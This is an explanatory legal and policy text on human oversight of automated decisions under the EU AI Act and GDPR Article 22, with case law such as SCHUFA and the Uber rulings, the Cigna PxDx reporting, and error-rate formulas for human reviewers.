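The sentence in *Recital 73* that closely matches paragraph 103 has three parts, and only two have clear counterparts in the Act's binding articles. Article 26(2) requires overseers to be competent, trained and authorised, and Article 14(4)(e) provides for the system to respond to the operator, at least when the operator wants to stop it. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions the third part, operational constraints that the system itself cannot override.

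*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that a recital does not bind anyone by itself, but courts and authorities use it to interpret the articles. The EU's Court of Justice similarly said in *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989) that a recital may help to interpret a rule but cannot itself be one. An authority therefore could not penalise the rent-support company for breaching recital 73. It would have to show a breach of an article, and could use the recital to support its reading of that article. The recital still carries more weight than paragraph 103, because the EU's lawmakers adopted it as part of the Act, while the treaty's commentary states that it does not provide an authoritative interpretation.

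Article 14(3)(a) covers measures that the provider builds into the system. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) cites Article 14(1) and (3) and the recital to support the claim that providers must develop high-risk systems with operational constraints by design. This overstates the requirement, because a built-in measure can be a screen that displays conflicting income figures, which helps the caseworker but doesn't limit the system. Article 14(3) also lets the provider rely on measures for the deployer to implement, and the recital calls for constraints only "where appropriate".

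A narrower version of their reading is more convincing. Suppose the rent-support software can send refusals at night, when no caseworker is on duty to read a warning screen. Blocking letters until morning may then be the only measure commensurate with the risk. If so, Article 14 seems to require a constraint, and the recital helps to show that the software should not be able to lift the block itself, since otherwise nobody could rely on it to protect claimants. During the day, with a caseworker approving each refusal, the company could reasonably choose another measure. Article 14(3)(a) thus imposes the recital's duty where nothing weaker would control the risk, though no court has yet decided the point. The section "Operational constraints the system cannot override" explains how engineers make such a limit hold.

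### Effective oversight, or only the possibility of it

Much of Article 14 is about making oversight possible. The system must be one that people "can" oversee effectively, and the provider must "enable" them to understand it. Critics doubt that this requires anyone to actually oversee the system well.

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads Article 14 as a standard of capability, which requires that a human be able to override the output but not that one be present. Bauer argues that neither a regulator nor a customer can easily verify this ability. They can see that the agency assigned a caseworker and gave her a training course, but that is poor evidence that she would notice a wrong refusal. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that providers can certify the ability only by promising to pay when oversight fails. That may work between companies, where a customer can negotiate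 the contract. It would do little for the cleaner, who has no contract with the provider and may never discover that the oversight failed.

Corrêa and colleagues attribute the weakness to how the Act divides the work between provider and deployer. The provider chooses the oversight measures but may know little about the office where people will use them, while the deployer knows the office but mostly carries out the provider's choices. The Act does not explicitly require the two to work together on oversight before the system is first used. Its rules on monitoring after sale let the provider learn from deployers how well the measures work, but by then the system is already being used to decide claims. They also object that Article 14 concentrates on technical tools such as interfaces and omits how the work is organised. The caseworker, whom they call the "last and weakest link", may then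 be blamed for a process that someone else designed. They therefore read the deployer's freedom to organise its staff as implying a duty to define and test the overseers' tasks. This duty would be sensible, but Article 26 does not state it.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways for an auditor to decide whether an agency complies. With a checklist, the auditor would ask whether the overseers have had adequate training and been told about their tendency to trust the system too much, and whether there is a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers would work with the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they detected faulty outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the right decisions.

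Suppose two agencies use the rent-support system and give their caseworkers the same half-day course, authority and stop button. Both pass the checklist. Each agency then plants 50 wrongly proposed refusals among a month's files. Caseworkers at the first agency catch 35, and those at the second, who have three minutes per file, catch 10. The empirical test reveals this difference, which the checklist misses. The test would also need to count how many correct proposals the caseworkers overturned, since a caseworker who rejected every proposed refusal would catch all 50.

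Empirical tests have problems of their own. They need specialists in psychology or user research, and results from one setting may not carry over to another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat them, though a software update or a change of staff could make old results unreliable. Planted arithmetic errors are easy to count, but some outcomes lack an agreed right answer. Experts define fairness, for example, in several ways that no system can satisfy at once. Langer and colleagues suggest using an empirical test only where the checklist leaves doubt. That would save money, but the second agency in the example would not have been tested, because its checklist left no doubt. Testing a small random sample of agencies, including some with perfect checklists, would guard against this.

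The Act gives some support to those who want empirical tests. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, to ensure that the systems comply with the Act's requirements for them, including Article 14. A regulator could reasonably infer that a provider should test whether typical caseworkers can catch the system's errors, and decide beforehand what catch rate is good enough. But the provider sets the threshold, and it tests before the second agency decides to allow three minutes per file. The Act therefore offers a plausible basis for testing whether people can oversee a system, but a much weaker one for testing whether a particular agency's staff actually oversee it.

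### Standards and the 2026 postponement

Technical standards could settle much of this. When the EU publishes the reference of a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. If the standard on oversight is a checklist, a provider could satisfy the checklist and leave the authority to prove that the provider's oversight falls short. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if auditors accept justifications a company constructs afterwards.

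In May 2026, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (Data Protection Report, 2026) listed no published draft standard on human oversight. Three drafts, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, were open for public comment, and most of the others were still in preparation. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are developing separate guidance on human oversight (ISO/IEC 42105), but an international standard creates the presumption of conformity only if the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard. The amended Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26.

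*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. The EU's lawmakers cited delays in the standards and in the creation of national authorities among their reasons. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems on the Annex III list, such as the rent-support system | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
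| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission had proposed linking the duties' start date to the availability of standards, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. The duties will therefore apply to the rent-support system from December 2027, even if no oversight standard is finished by then.

The regulation did not amend Article 14, as the European Commission's consolidated text shows. But the article may apply to fewer products than before. Machinery now falls under its own safety law, to which the Commission must add matching requirements by August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit how Article 14 applies where sector rules give equal or better protection.

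Systems already in use get more time. If the agency starts using the rent-support system before 2 December 2027, and the provider does not significantly change its design, the oversight duties apply only from 2 August 2030. The 2030 deadline covers only systems intended for public authorities, so a bank could keep using an older credit-scoring system indefinitely without these duties, as long as its design did not change significantly. According to recital 39 of the amending regulation, the exception also covers new copies of an old model, so a provider that sold its first copy in November 2027 could sell an identical one to another bank in 2029 under the exception. This rule appears only in the recital, and a court would have to decide whether the wording of Article 111(2), which contains the exception, supports it.

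## When a person's part in a decision counts as meaningful

Most of the AI Act's duties towards the cleaner will not apply before December 2027, but an older EU rule already covers some refusals like hers. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Whether the rent-support agency has to follow it therefore depends on what the caseworkers do. The rule does not apply if they investigate each claim, but it probably does if they approve 300 refusals in ten minutes, even though a person has approved every one.

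### Gates and corrections

Engineers and lawyers often use the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define them by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, but the person can prevent, change or override them. They compare the first role to a gate and call the second corrective.

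Suppose all the agency's caseworkers fall ill for a week. The 300 proposed refusals wait in a queue if the caseworkers have the gate role, but go out as letters if they have the corrective role. A scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) places these arrangements on neighbouring levels. At level 5 the computer acts if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object. Baum and Laux consider this a difference in kind, because if the person does nothing, the decision is held at level 5 but goes through at level 6.

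The corrective role has three modes, which differ in when the person acts. In the synchronous mode, the person can stop an individual decision before it takes effect, as when a caseworker watches refusals appear on a screen and holds back the cleaner's. In the asynchronous mode, the person examines past decisions, perhaps in a weekly audit, and changes how the system handles later ones. An auditor who noticed the cleaner's busy month might have the system average income over a year, which would help later claimants but not her. In the anticipatory mode, the person sets limits before the system runs and revises them after seeing how it behaves (see "Operational constraints the system cannot override"). Baum and Laux regard a limit as ordinary design if nobody can revisit it during the system's life.

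A caseworker who reverses the cleaner's refusal after the letter has gone out does not quite fit any of these modes. She acts too late for the synchronous mode, but she changes an individual decision, which people in the asynchronous mode do not. The simplest solution is to treat the appeal as a separate process. She is the gate in that process because it produces nothing without her, although she had no part in the original refusal. Baum and Laux accept that a person's role depends on where one draws the boundaries of a process. In their example of an automated car, the driver has to confirm each lane change, can override the choice of route, and has no time to intervene in emergency braking.

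Asking what happens if nobody acts also separates arrangements that look alike:

| Arrangement | If the caseworker does nothing | Her role |
|---|---|---|
| She must sign each refusal | The refusal waits | Gate |
| She has 24 hours to veto each refusal | The letter goes out | Corrective |
| The week's refusals go out at 5 p.m. on Friday unless she removes some | The letters go out | Corrective |
| The week's refusals go out when she presses "release" | All 300 letters wait | Gate |

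Baum and Laux treat a mandatory sign-off as a gate, even when it has become routine. They place decisions "released only after batch review" in the synchronous corrective mode, because someone can still intervene before the decisions take effect. That classification fits the Friday deadline but not the "release" button, which is a gate by their own definition. The 300 refusals can't go out until the caseworker presses the button, but the caseworker may not have read any of them.

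So a person can be indispensable to a decision without influencing it. Baum and Laux use "human oversight" only for a corrective role, in which the person is prepared and able to monitor the system and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. They argue that this can protect people better than requiring sign-off from someone who approves everything. That is true when a data feed breaks, because a duty manager who halts the system could prevent hundreds of wrong refusals. But the cleaner's busy month does not show up in the totals, so someone has to open her file to notice it.

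The same person can hold both roles, but Baum and Laux warn that people who help run a process may struggle to judge it critically. If an agency cannot separate the roles, they suggest that someone independent of the daily work should look for patterns across many decisions.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR gives the refusal of an online loan application as an example of a decision that may have a similarly significant effect.

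Article 22(2) makes three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. People then have further protections, including the right to human intervention when the organisation relies on the contract or consent exception (see "Human review after a decision, and the right to contest it").

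The rent-support agency has no contract with the cleaner, and consent from someone who needs the money to keep her home could hardly count as freely given. The agency would therefore need a law authorising it to send refusals without a caseworker. A bank could more easily rely on the contract exception, though it would have to show that automation was necessary.

If "solely" were read literally, the agency could avoid all this with very little effort. A caseworker who spent two seconds approving each refusal would finish a week's 300 refusals in ten minutes, and a person would have taken part in every decision. Baum and Laux criticise Article 22 for this. They argue that a person's presence is enough under its wording, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires the overseer to be effective. Their criticism applies more to the text of Article 22 than to how it is applied, because regulators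 and courts have refused to accept presence alone.

### When the score is the decision

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed one way around the rule. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives lenders scores estimating how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. The agency told her the score and explained its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, since the lenders decided whom to lend to.

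The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, and the lender could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

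Adding a nominal human step does not avoid Article 22, because the judgment places the decision before that step. Suppose a bank employee must approve every loan refusal and always follows the score. In Baum and Laux's terms, the employee is a gate in the process that ends with the refusal, but has no role in the process that ends with the score. If the score is already the decision, the employee's later signature does not take it outside Article 22. The bank would have to rely less on the score to avoid the rule.

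The Court did not define "draws strongly", so it is uncertain how heavily a bank can rely on a score before it meets that test. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores almost certainly meets it. A bank that checks payslips and bank statements and refuses 60 of every 100 such applicants has a good argument that the score is only one factor.

The case also involved two organisations, whereas the rent-support agency both calculates the score and decides the claim. The gap in explanations does not arise for the agency, because it has access to all the relevant information or can require it from the provider. But the concern about evading the rule is just as strong. A court would probably disregard the two-second approvals, either by treating the score as the decision or by finding that the caseworker played no real part in the refusal.

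### How regulators and courts define "meaningful"

The word "meaningful" appears not in Article 22(1) but in guidelines on automated decisions by the EU's national data protection authorities, which were revised in February 2018 and later endorsed by the authorities' joint body, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight must be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how far people are involved and at what stage.

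The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard in April 2023, in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber argued that a specialist team had investigated and made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the team's involvement was much more than symbolic. The drivers had also had no chance to give that team their side.

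Ola assigned drivers automated fraud probability scores and earnings profiles, which it used in allocating work. The court ordered Ola to explain how it used them. Like *SCHUFA*, this ruling covers scores and profiles that affect people before anyone makes a formal decision about them. The Uber ruling is more useful for judging human review, because it puts the burden of proof on the company. By the same standard, the rent-support agency would need evidence of what its caseworkers did with the files, not just a list of their names.

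In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which amended the country's post-Brexit version of the GDPR, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it lets the government specify by regulation which cases do or do not qualify. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in its guidance on AI that reviewers should weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the available input data and any additional factors, and be able to go against the recommendation.

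The UK's definition resembles the one in the EU guidelines, but it has different consequences. In the EU, a decision without meaningful human involvement is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. In the UK, such decisions are now generally lawful as long as the organisation provides safeguards, though stricter conditions remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records. A British agency that admitted its caseworkers had no meaningful involvement would usually owe claimants explanations and a way to contest the result, but it might not have to stop making decisions this way.

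In its briefing, which it does not offer as legal interpretation, the EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. A caseworker with ample time and authority does not meet this definition if her changes make the decisions worse, and it is unclear whether she meets it if the system leaves her nothing to improve. The criteria in the guidelines and from the ICO are instead her working conditions and her ability to influence the result. These are easier to apply to a single refusal, because nobody can tell from one file whether a caseworker improves decisions in general.

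### A working test

These sources support a test with five parts. A person's involvement in a decision is meaningful if:

- she has the authority to change the result, in practice as well as on paper;
- she is competent to judge this kind of case;
- she has the information on which the result should depend, and not just the system's conclusion;
- she has enough time to use it;
- there is a real possibility that her involvement will lead to a different result.

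The regulators' texts explicitly list authority, competence and information. The duty to consider the relevant data also implies that reviewers need enough time to read it. If the rent-support records take four minutes per file to read, a caseworker needs at least 20 hours of the week to review 300 refusals. An agency that sets aside five hours allows one minute per file, so it can know in advance that its review will fail.

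A reviewer's authority is easy to overstate. The EDPS notes that staff may hesitate to overrule a system for fear of the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. It also describes how Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. Around 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, so its involvement would fail the first part of the test regardless of its members' expertise.

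The fifth part, the possibility of a different result, depends on what the reviewer would have done with a different file. A reviewer who approves a correct refusal changes nothing, but she may still have done her job. The test is whether she would probably have found and acted on a good reason to decide differently if the file had contained one. Baum and Laux make a similar point about monitors who watch and decide not to intervene. Their watching has no causal effect on that output, but they would have prevented a defective one.

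In principle, the fifth part alone decides whether a person's role is meaningful, and people usually fail it because they lack one of the other four. Listing those four is still useful because an auditor can check a caseworker's workload and access rights before any claimant suffers, while it is harder to find out what the caseworker would have done. Whether the caseworker's role is meaningful can also vary with the type of claim. The same caseworker may reliably notice a mistake in someone's income but have no way to learn about undocumented hardship.

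### A signature every 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system used by the American health insurer Cigna. The system compared the test or procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flagged claims where the two did not match Cigna's list. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to the report, they denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that submitting 50 denials took about ten seconds.

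Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. The company said PxDx was a simple code-matching tool, did not use AI, and sped up payment for routine procedures. It added that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care.

The GDPR did not apply to these American claims, but they illustrate the test well. The doctors presumably had the authority to approve a claim and the medical competence to judge it, and the denials needed their signatures. But they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, which is too short to read a patient's records. A few claims could have received careful reviews, but most could not have. If the reported figures are right, the doctors' involvement in most of these denials was not meaningful, because they would have signed even if the records had justified payment.

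Cigna's reply does not answer this objection. The harm was smaller because patients had already received treatment, though some would have had to pay the bill. The point about simple code matching is more interesting because, if a denial follows mechanically from a list of approved combinations, a doctor may have little to add to each claim, and the medical judgement went into writing the list. Cigna could reasonably defend such a process as automated decisions under rules that doctors wrote, but it would then have to defend the list and could not also present the signatures as individual medical reviews.

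### A reviewer who sees only the score

Suppose the cleaner's caseworker has ten minutes per claim, long experience and full authority, but her screen shows only "41: refuse". She can apply the cut-off again, as the software already has, or guess whether to depart from it. She lacks the information for a meaningful review, and her time, experience and authority cannot make up for that. A lender's employee who sees only a credit score is in the same position.

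Adding an explanation may not help much. Suppose the screen also shows "usual monthly income: €2,400", a figure the system took from the cleaner's one busy month. The caseworker would now have a reason for the refusal, but it would repeat the same mistake and make it more convincing. She needs the monthly payslips, or at least an easy way to open them and enough time to do so.

Baum and Laux describe a subtler version of this problem. Sometimes a person's judgement depends on how the system represents the world, so the person could not have formed it separately and then compared it with the system's output. Their example is an intensive care doctor who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that it has shaped the doctor's sense of which patients are in danger. The doctor may still overrule the system, but is less able to notice dangers the system misses. A caseworker who has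 seen only scored claims for five years could have the same difficulty, even with the payslips in front of her.

### A reviewer who never disagrees

It is hardest to judge whether a caseworker's part in a decision is meaningful when she has approved every refusal the system proposed and the system is nearly always right. Her record alone does not show whether she reads the files, because an attentive reviewer and an inattentive one would both approve a correct proposal.

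Her record becomes more informative once the agency has an independent estimate of the system's error rate. Suppose 1 in 200 proposed refusals is wrong, and errors occur independently. In a week with 300 refusals, the chance that none is wrong is 0.995 to the power of 300, or about 22%. Even a caseworker who catches every error would agree with every refusal in roughly one week out of five. Over ten weeks and 3,000 refusals, the expected number of errors is 15, and the chance of none is about 1 in 3 million. A caseworker who has never disagreed by then is almost certainly missing errors.

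If only 1 in 10,000 refusals is wrong, the same ten weeks would contain no errors about 74% of the time, and the agency could learn almost nothing about her from her perfect agreement. It would have to test her another way, such as by planting wrong refusals among her files or having her record a view on some claims before she sees the score (see "How well reviewers catch a system's errors").

*SCHUFA* makes this case harder. Lenders almost always refused applicants with poor scores, which helped to show that they drew strongly on the score, and a court might see the caseworker's perfect agreement in the same way. But she could agree with every score without relying on any of them. If she reads the payslips and reaches her own conclusions, she would refuse the same claims without any score, and her involvement is meaningful. After the Uber ruling, the agency should still expect to have to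 prove this, and conclusions she recorded before seeing the scores would be much better evidence than her signature.

One practical objection is that such a review wastes money. Reviewing 10,000 refusals at four minutes each takes 667 hours. If only one is wrong, the agency could probably prevent more harm by spending that time elsewhere. That may justify reviewing fewer refusals if the aim is to catch errors, but it does not make an inattentive review meaningful.

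### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law. (The Digital Omnibus on AI was a separate proposal.) The Commission wanted to replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed under certain conditions. It also wanted to change the contract exception so that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have taken the same decision.

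A reasonable argument supports the change to the contract exception. Given enough time, a person could make almost any decision a computer makes, so the exception would hardly ever apply if "necessary" meant that no person could make the decision. An online lender that promises an answer within a minute would not know whether it was breaking the law. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) calls the change the Commission's most useful clarification of Article 22. Barczentewicz, who complains more generally that regulators have interpreted the GDPR too broadly, wanted the clarification in the binding text.

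In *Beyond Simplification*, EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, argues against the change because whether automation counts as necessary would depend on how a company chooses to design its service. A bank could dismiss its loan officers, promise instant answers and then cite that promise as the reason it needs automation. EDRi also objects to turning a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions, and warns that human intervention could become a formality when companies automate decisions on a large scale.

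The objection about necessity is the most persuasive of these. The Commission's wording would have removed the obvious way to challenge the bank, which is to show that loan officers could do the work. But a regulator could take a middle position between EDRi's strict reading, which requires automation to be indispensable, and a test that any efficient system would pass. It could ask whether having humans decide would defeat something that the customer, and not only the company, wants from the contract.

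The change from prohibition to permission is smaller than it looks, because "not allowed unless" and "allowed only if" cover the same decisions when the conditions are the same. The wording could still matter in court, since judges tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and *SCHUFA* treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. The proposal would have weakened human intervention mainly by increasing the number of automated decisions that people might ask someone to review.

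None of this would have changed the meaning of "solely", so a bank would still have needed to know whether its employees' involvement was meaningful. The cleaner would have been largely unaffected, because the agency does not decide her claim under a contract.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, removed most of the change during 2026. Its first compromise text, in February, deleted the amendment to Article 22 and the accompanying recital, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*. The recital returned in April. According to the Council of the EU's note on the second compromise, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the new text kept the prohibition with limited exemptions and moved the point about contracts to recital 38. The May version again used the words "right not to be subject", as Barczentewicz reports, and asked the EDPB to write guidelines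 on the criteria for profiling decisions under Article 22.

The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of 22 June, kept the clarification in recital 38. Under it, a company could fully automate a contractual decision even though a person could also take it, but should use the less intrusive method if several automated ones were equally effective. That requirement does not help someone who wants a person to decide, because it applies only to the choice between automated methods. Recitals are not binding, so a court could still read "necessary" more strictly.

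The member states' ambassadors failed to agree on the package on 7 October but settled the Council's position on 21 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl (2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and in early October its political camps were still far apart, according to Ströbele Romero (2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). The current Article 22 still applies until the two institutions agree on a text.

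## Human review before a decision takes effect

Prior review, or review before a decision takes effect, may take four minutes or four days, as long as the decision has no consequences in the meantime. Both a gate, which holds the decision until a person approves it, and a 24-hour veto, which gives a person 24 hours to block the decision before it takes effect, allow prior review.

In some arrangements that look like prior review, the reviewer sees the case only after the decision has taken effect. If the agency stops a claimant's payments on Monday "pending review" and a caseworker opens the file on Thursday, the claimant has already gone three days without money. Review also comes too late if the agency shares a fraud flag with other departments before anyone has checked it.

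### Designs and their costs

How long prior review takes depends mainly on which files a person opens. For the rent-support system, the times in the table are four minutes to read a file and ten minutes to decide a claim without a proposal.

| Design | Files a week | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| A caseworker approves every result | 1,000 | 67 hours |
| A caseworker approves every refusal | 300 | 20 hours |
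| A caseworker decides the claims closest to the cut-off | 200 | 13 hours |
| Two caseworkers separately approve every refusal | 300, each read twice | 40 hours |
| A caseworker decides before seeing the proposal | 600 | 100 hours |

Reviewing only refusals saves 47 hours compared with reviewing everything, but nobody then looks for mistaken grants. Reviewing the claims closest to the cut-off takes even less time, but it relies on the system's own scores to identify uncertain claims. The cleaner's score of 41 would probably send her file to a caseworker, but a claimant wrongly scored at 5 would get no review. An agency can also select files by what is at stake. For example, it can hold every refusal where the claimant has received an eviction notice, but only if the form includes a question about eviction.

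The last design protects the caseworker's independence, and Baum and Laux say the value of a human check often depends on that independence. It covers 600 files because the agency has to mix 300 proposed grants in with the 300 proposed refusals. A caseworker who received only proposed refusals would know the system's answer before opening the file. The agency also needs a rule for disagreements, and sending them to a third person takes more time.

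Claimants usually wait much longer than the four minutes it takes to read a file. If the caseworkers can review 300 refusals a week and a broken data feed produces 600, the last claimant waits two weeks. The backlog then remains until the agency adds staff or has a quiet week. For someone whose rent is due on the first, a slow review can do the same damage as a refusal. When the agency reviews only refusals, those who wait include the people the system wrongly proposed to refuse.

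### When review lowers the error rate

Whether all this work reduces errors depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. After review, the remaining errors are those the reviewer missed, *e*(1 − *c*), and those the reviewer introduced, (1 − *e*)*f*. The new error rate is therefore:

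*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is lower than *e* only if the reviewer corrects more outputs than she spoils, so that *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Rearranged, the condition is:

*c*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one. At an error rate of 5% there are 19, so a reviewer lowers the error rate only if she is more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one. A reviewer with *c* = 60% and *f* = 2% is 30 times as likely, and lowers the error rate from 5% to 3.9%. If the system's error rate is only 2%, there are 49 correct outputs for every wrong one, and the same reviewer raises the error rate to about 2.8%. Her changes leave the error rate the same when it starts at about 3.2%. If an agency buys a more accurate system, reviewers who used to lower the error rate can therefore start to raise it, even though they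 work exactly as before.

By the formula, reviewing only the claims closest to the cut-off leaves fewer errors in the rent-support system than reviewing every claim. Of the system's 50 weekly errors, 40 fall among the 200 claims closest to the cut-off, where the error rate is 20%. If caseworkers review only those claims, they leave 16 errors and introduce about 3, which makes 29 with the 10 errors among the other 800 claims. If they review all 1,000 claims, they also correct 6 of those 10 errors but introduce about 16 more, which brings the total to 39.

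This assumes that the caseworkers are as accurate on close cases as on easy ones, which is unlikely. If *c* falls to 40% and *f* rises to 8% near the cut-off, selective review leaves about 47 errors, barely fewer than with no review. The formula also assumes that each decision has only two possible results. When a system sets an amount of money, a reviewer can replace one wrong figure with another, so *c* should count only the errors she corrects.

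Telling reviewers to be more suspicious does not necessarily help. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish detecting a system's errors from a more demanding achievement they call synergy, which also requires people to leave good outputs alone. If a warning about the software raises *c* from 60% to 80% but also raises *f* from 2% to 4%, the caseworkers catch many more errors, yet the final error rate rises from 3.9% to 4.8%. An agency that reports only how many errors its staff caught would count this as progress. (For measured values of *c* and *f*, see "How well reviewers catch a system's errors".)

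### When a wrongful refusal costs more

The error rate counts every mistake equally, whereas Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how severe the harm is as well as how likely it is. The cleaner may lose her home if she is wrongly refused, which is a more severe harm than the agency losing some money on a wrongful grant.

Call the cost of a wrongful refusal *R* and that of a wrongful grant *G*. When a caseworker reviews proposed refusals, each correction saves *R* and each new mistake costs *G*. If *e* is now the share of proposed refusals that are wrong, review reduces total harm when:

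*c*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e* × *G*/*R*

Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed refusals are wrong and a wrongful refusal does ten times as much harm as a wrongful grant. The ratio the caseworker needs falls from 49 to 4.9, and hers is 30. She reverses 12 wrongful refusals and mistakenly grants about 20 claims. Errors rise from 20 to about 28, but the harm, measured in wrongful grants, falls from 200 to about 100.

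For proposed grants, her mistakes are instead the more harmful ones, so at the same 2% error rate she would need a ratio of 490. An agency that weighs errors this way should have its caseworkers review refusals but not grants, as in the European Commission's White Paper example about social security.

Somebody has to judge whether *R* is three or thirty times *G* and defend that judgement, because data cannot settle it. A wrong approval can also do more harm than a wrong refusal. A patient who has to wait for an acne cream usually suffers less than one who receives an unsafe drug. On that reasoning, a health insurer should have doctors check denials of care, while a service that prescribes drugs should have them check the prescriptions.

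### Where the law requires it

Laws that require prior review usually apply it to the result that lawmakers consider more dangerous. Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires two people to check biometric matches from remote identification, such as by cameras that scan faces in a crowd, but not from a phone that confirms its owner's face. The European Commission's published text requires the two people to verify the match "separately", so a second person who simply countersigns the first one's verdict does not satisfy the rule.

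We can use the formula to estimate the effect of a second reviewer. Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of false matches (*c*) and wrongly reject 2% of true ones (*f*), and they make their mistakes independently. A false match leads to action only if both miss it, so 16% of false matches get through instead of 40%. But either reviewer can block a true match, so the pair wrongly rejects about 4% of true matches instead of 2%. If 5% of matches are false, the overall error rate is about 4.6%, compared with 3.9% for one reviewer. The second reviewer is worth having only if acting on a false match is more than about one and a half times as harmful as missing a true one, which is plausible when the action is detaining someone.

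Yet the exception covers the authorities most likely to detain someone. The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A police force cannot decide this for itself and must rely on a law. If that law exists, Article 14(5) requires no other check in place of the two-person rule, and the force has only the general oversight duties in the rest of the article.

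An older EU rule for air travel doesn't have that exception. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send passenger name records, which include names, itineraries and payment details, to a national unit. The unit's software compares them with police databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A person must individually review every positive match, as European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains.

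The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) limited the directive's powers to what is strictly necessary. According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, the judgment requires member states to set clear, precise and objective criteria for the staff who verify matches. People affected must also be able to make an informed decision about whether to go to court. Patrick Breyer's *Court ruling on passenger data*, a press release from a politician who opposed the scheme, adds that black-box machine learning may not be used to assign passengers a risk value. This ban supports human review because an official can hardly verify a match if nobody can tell what produced it.

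According to the judgment, at least five out of six people whom the software flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false positives. With *e* at five-sixths, (1 − *e*)/*e* is only 0.2, so even a mediocre reviewer lowers the error rate. The government might still fear one missed terrorist more than a hundred needless checks. In that case it should find out how often its reviewers dismiss a true match, which the false-positive figure does not show.

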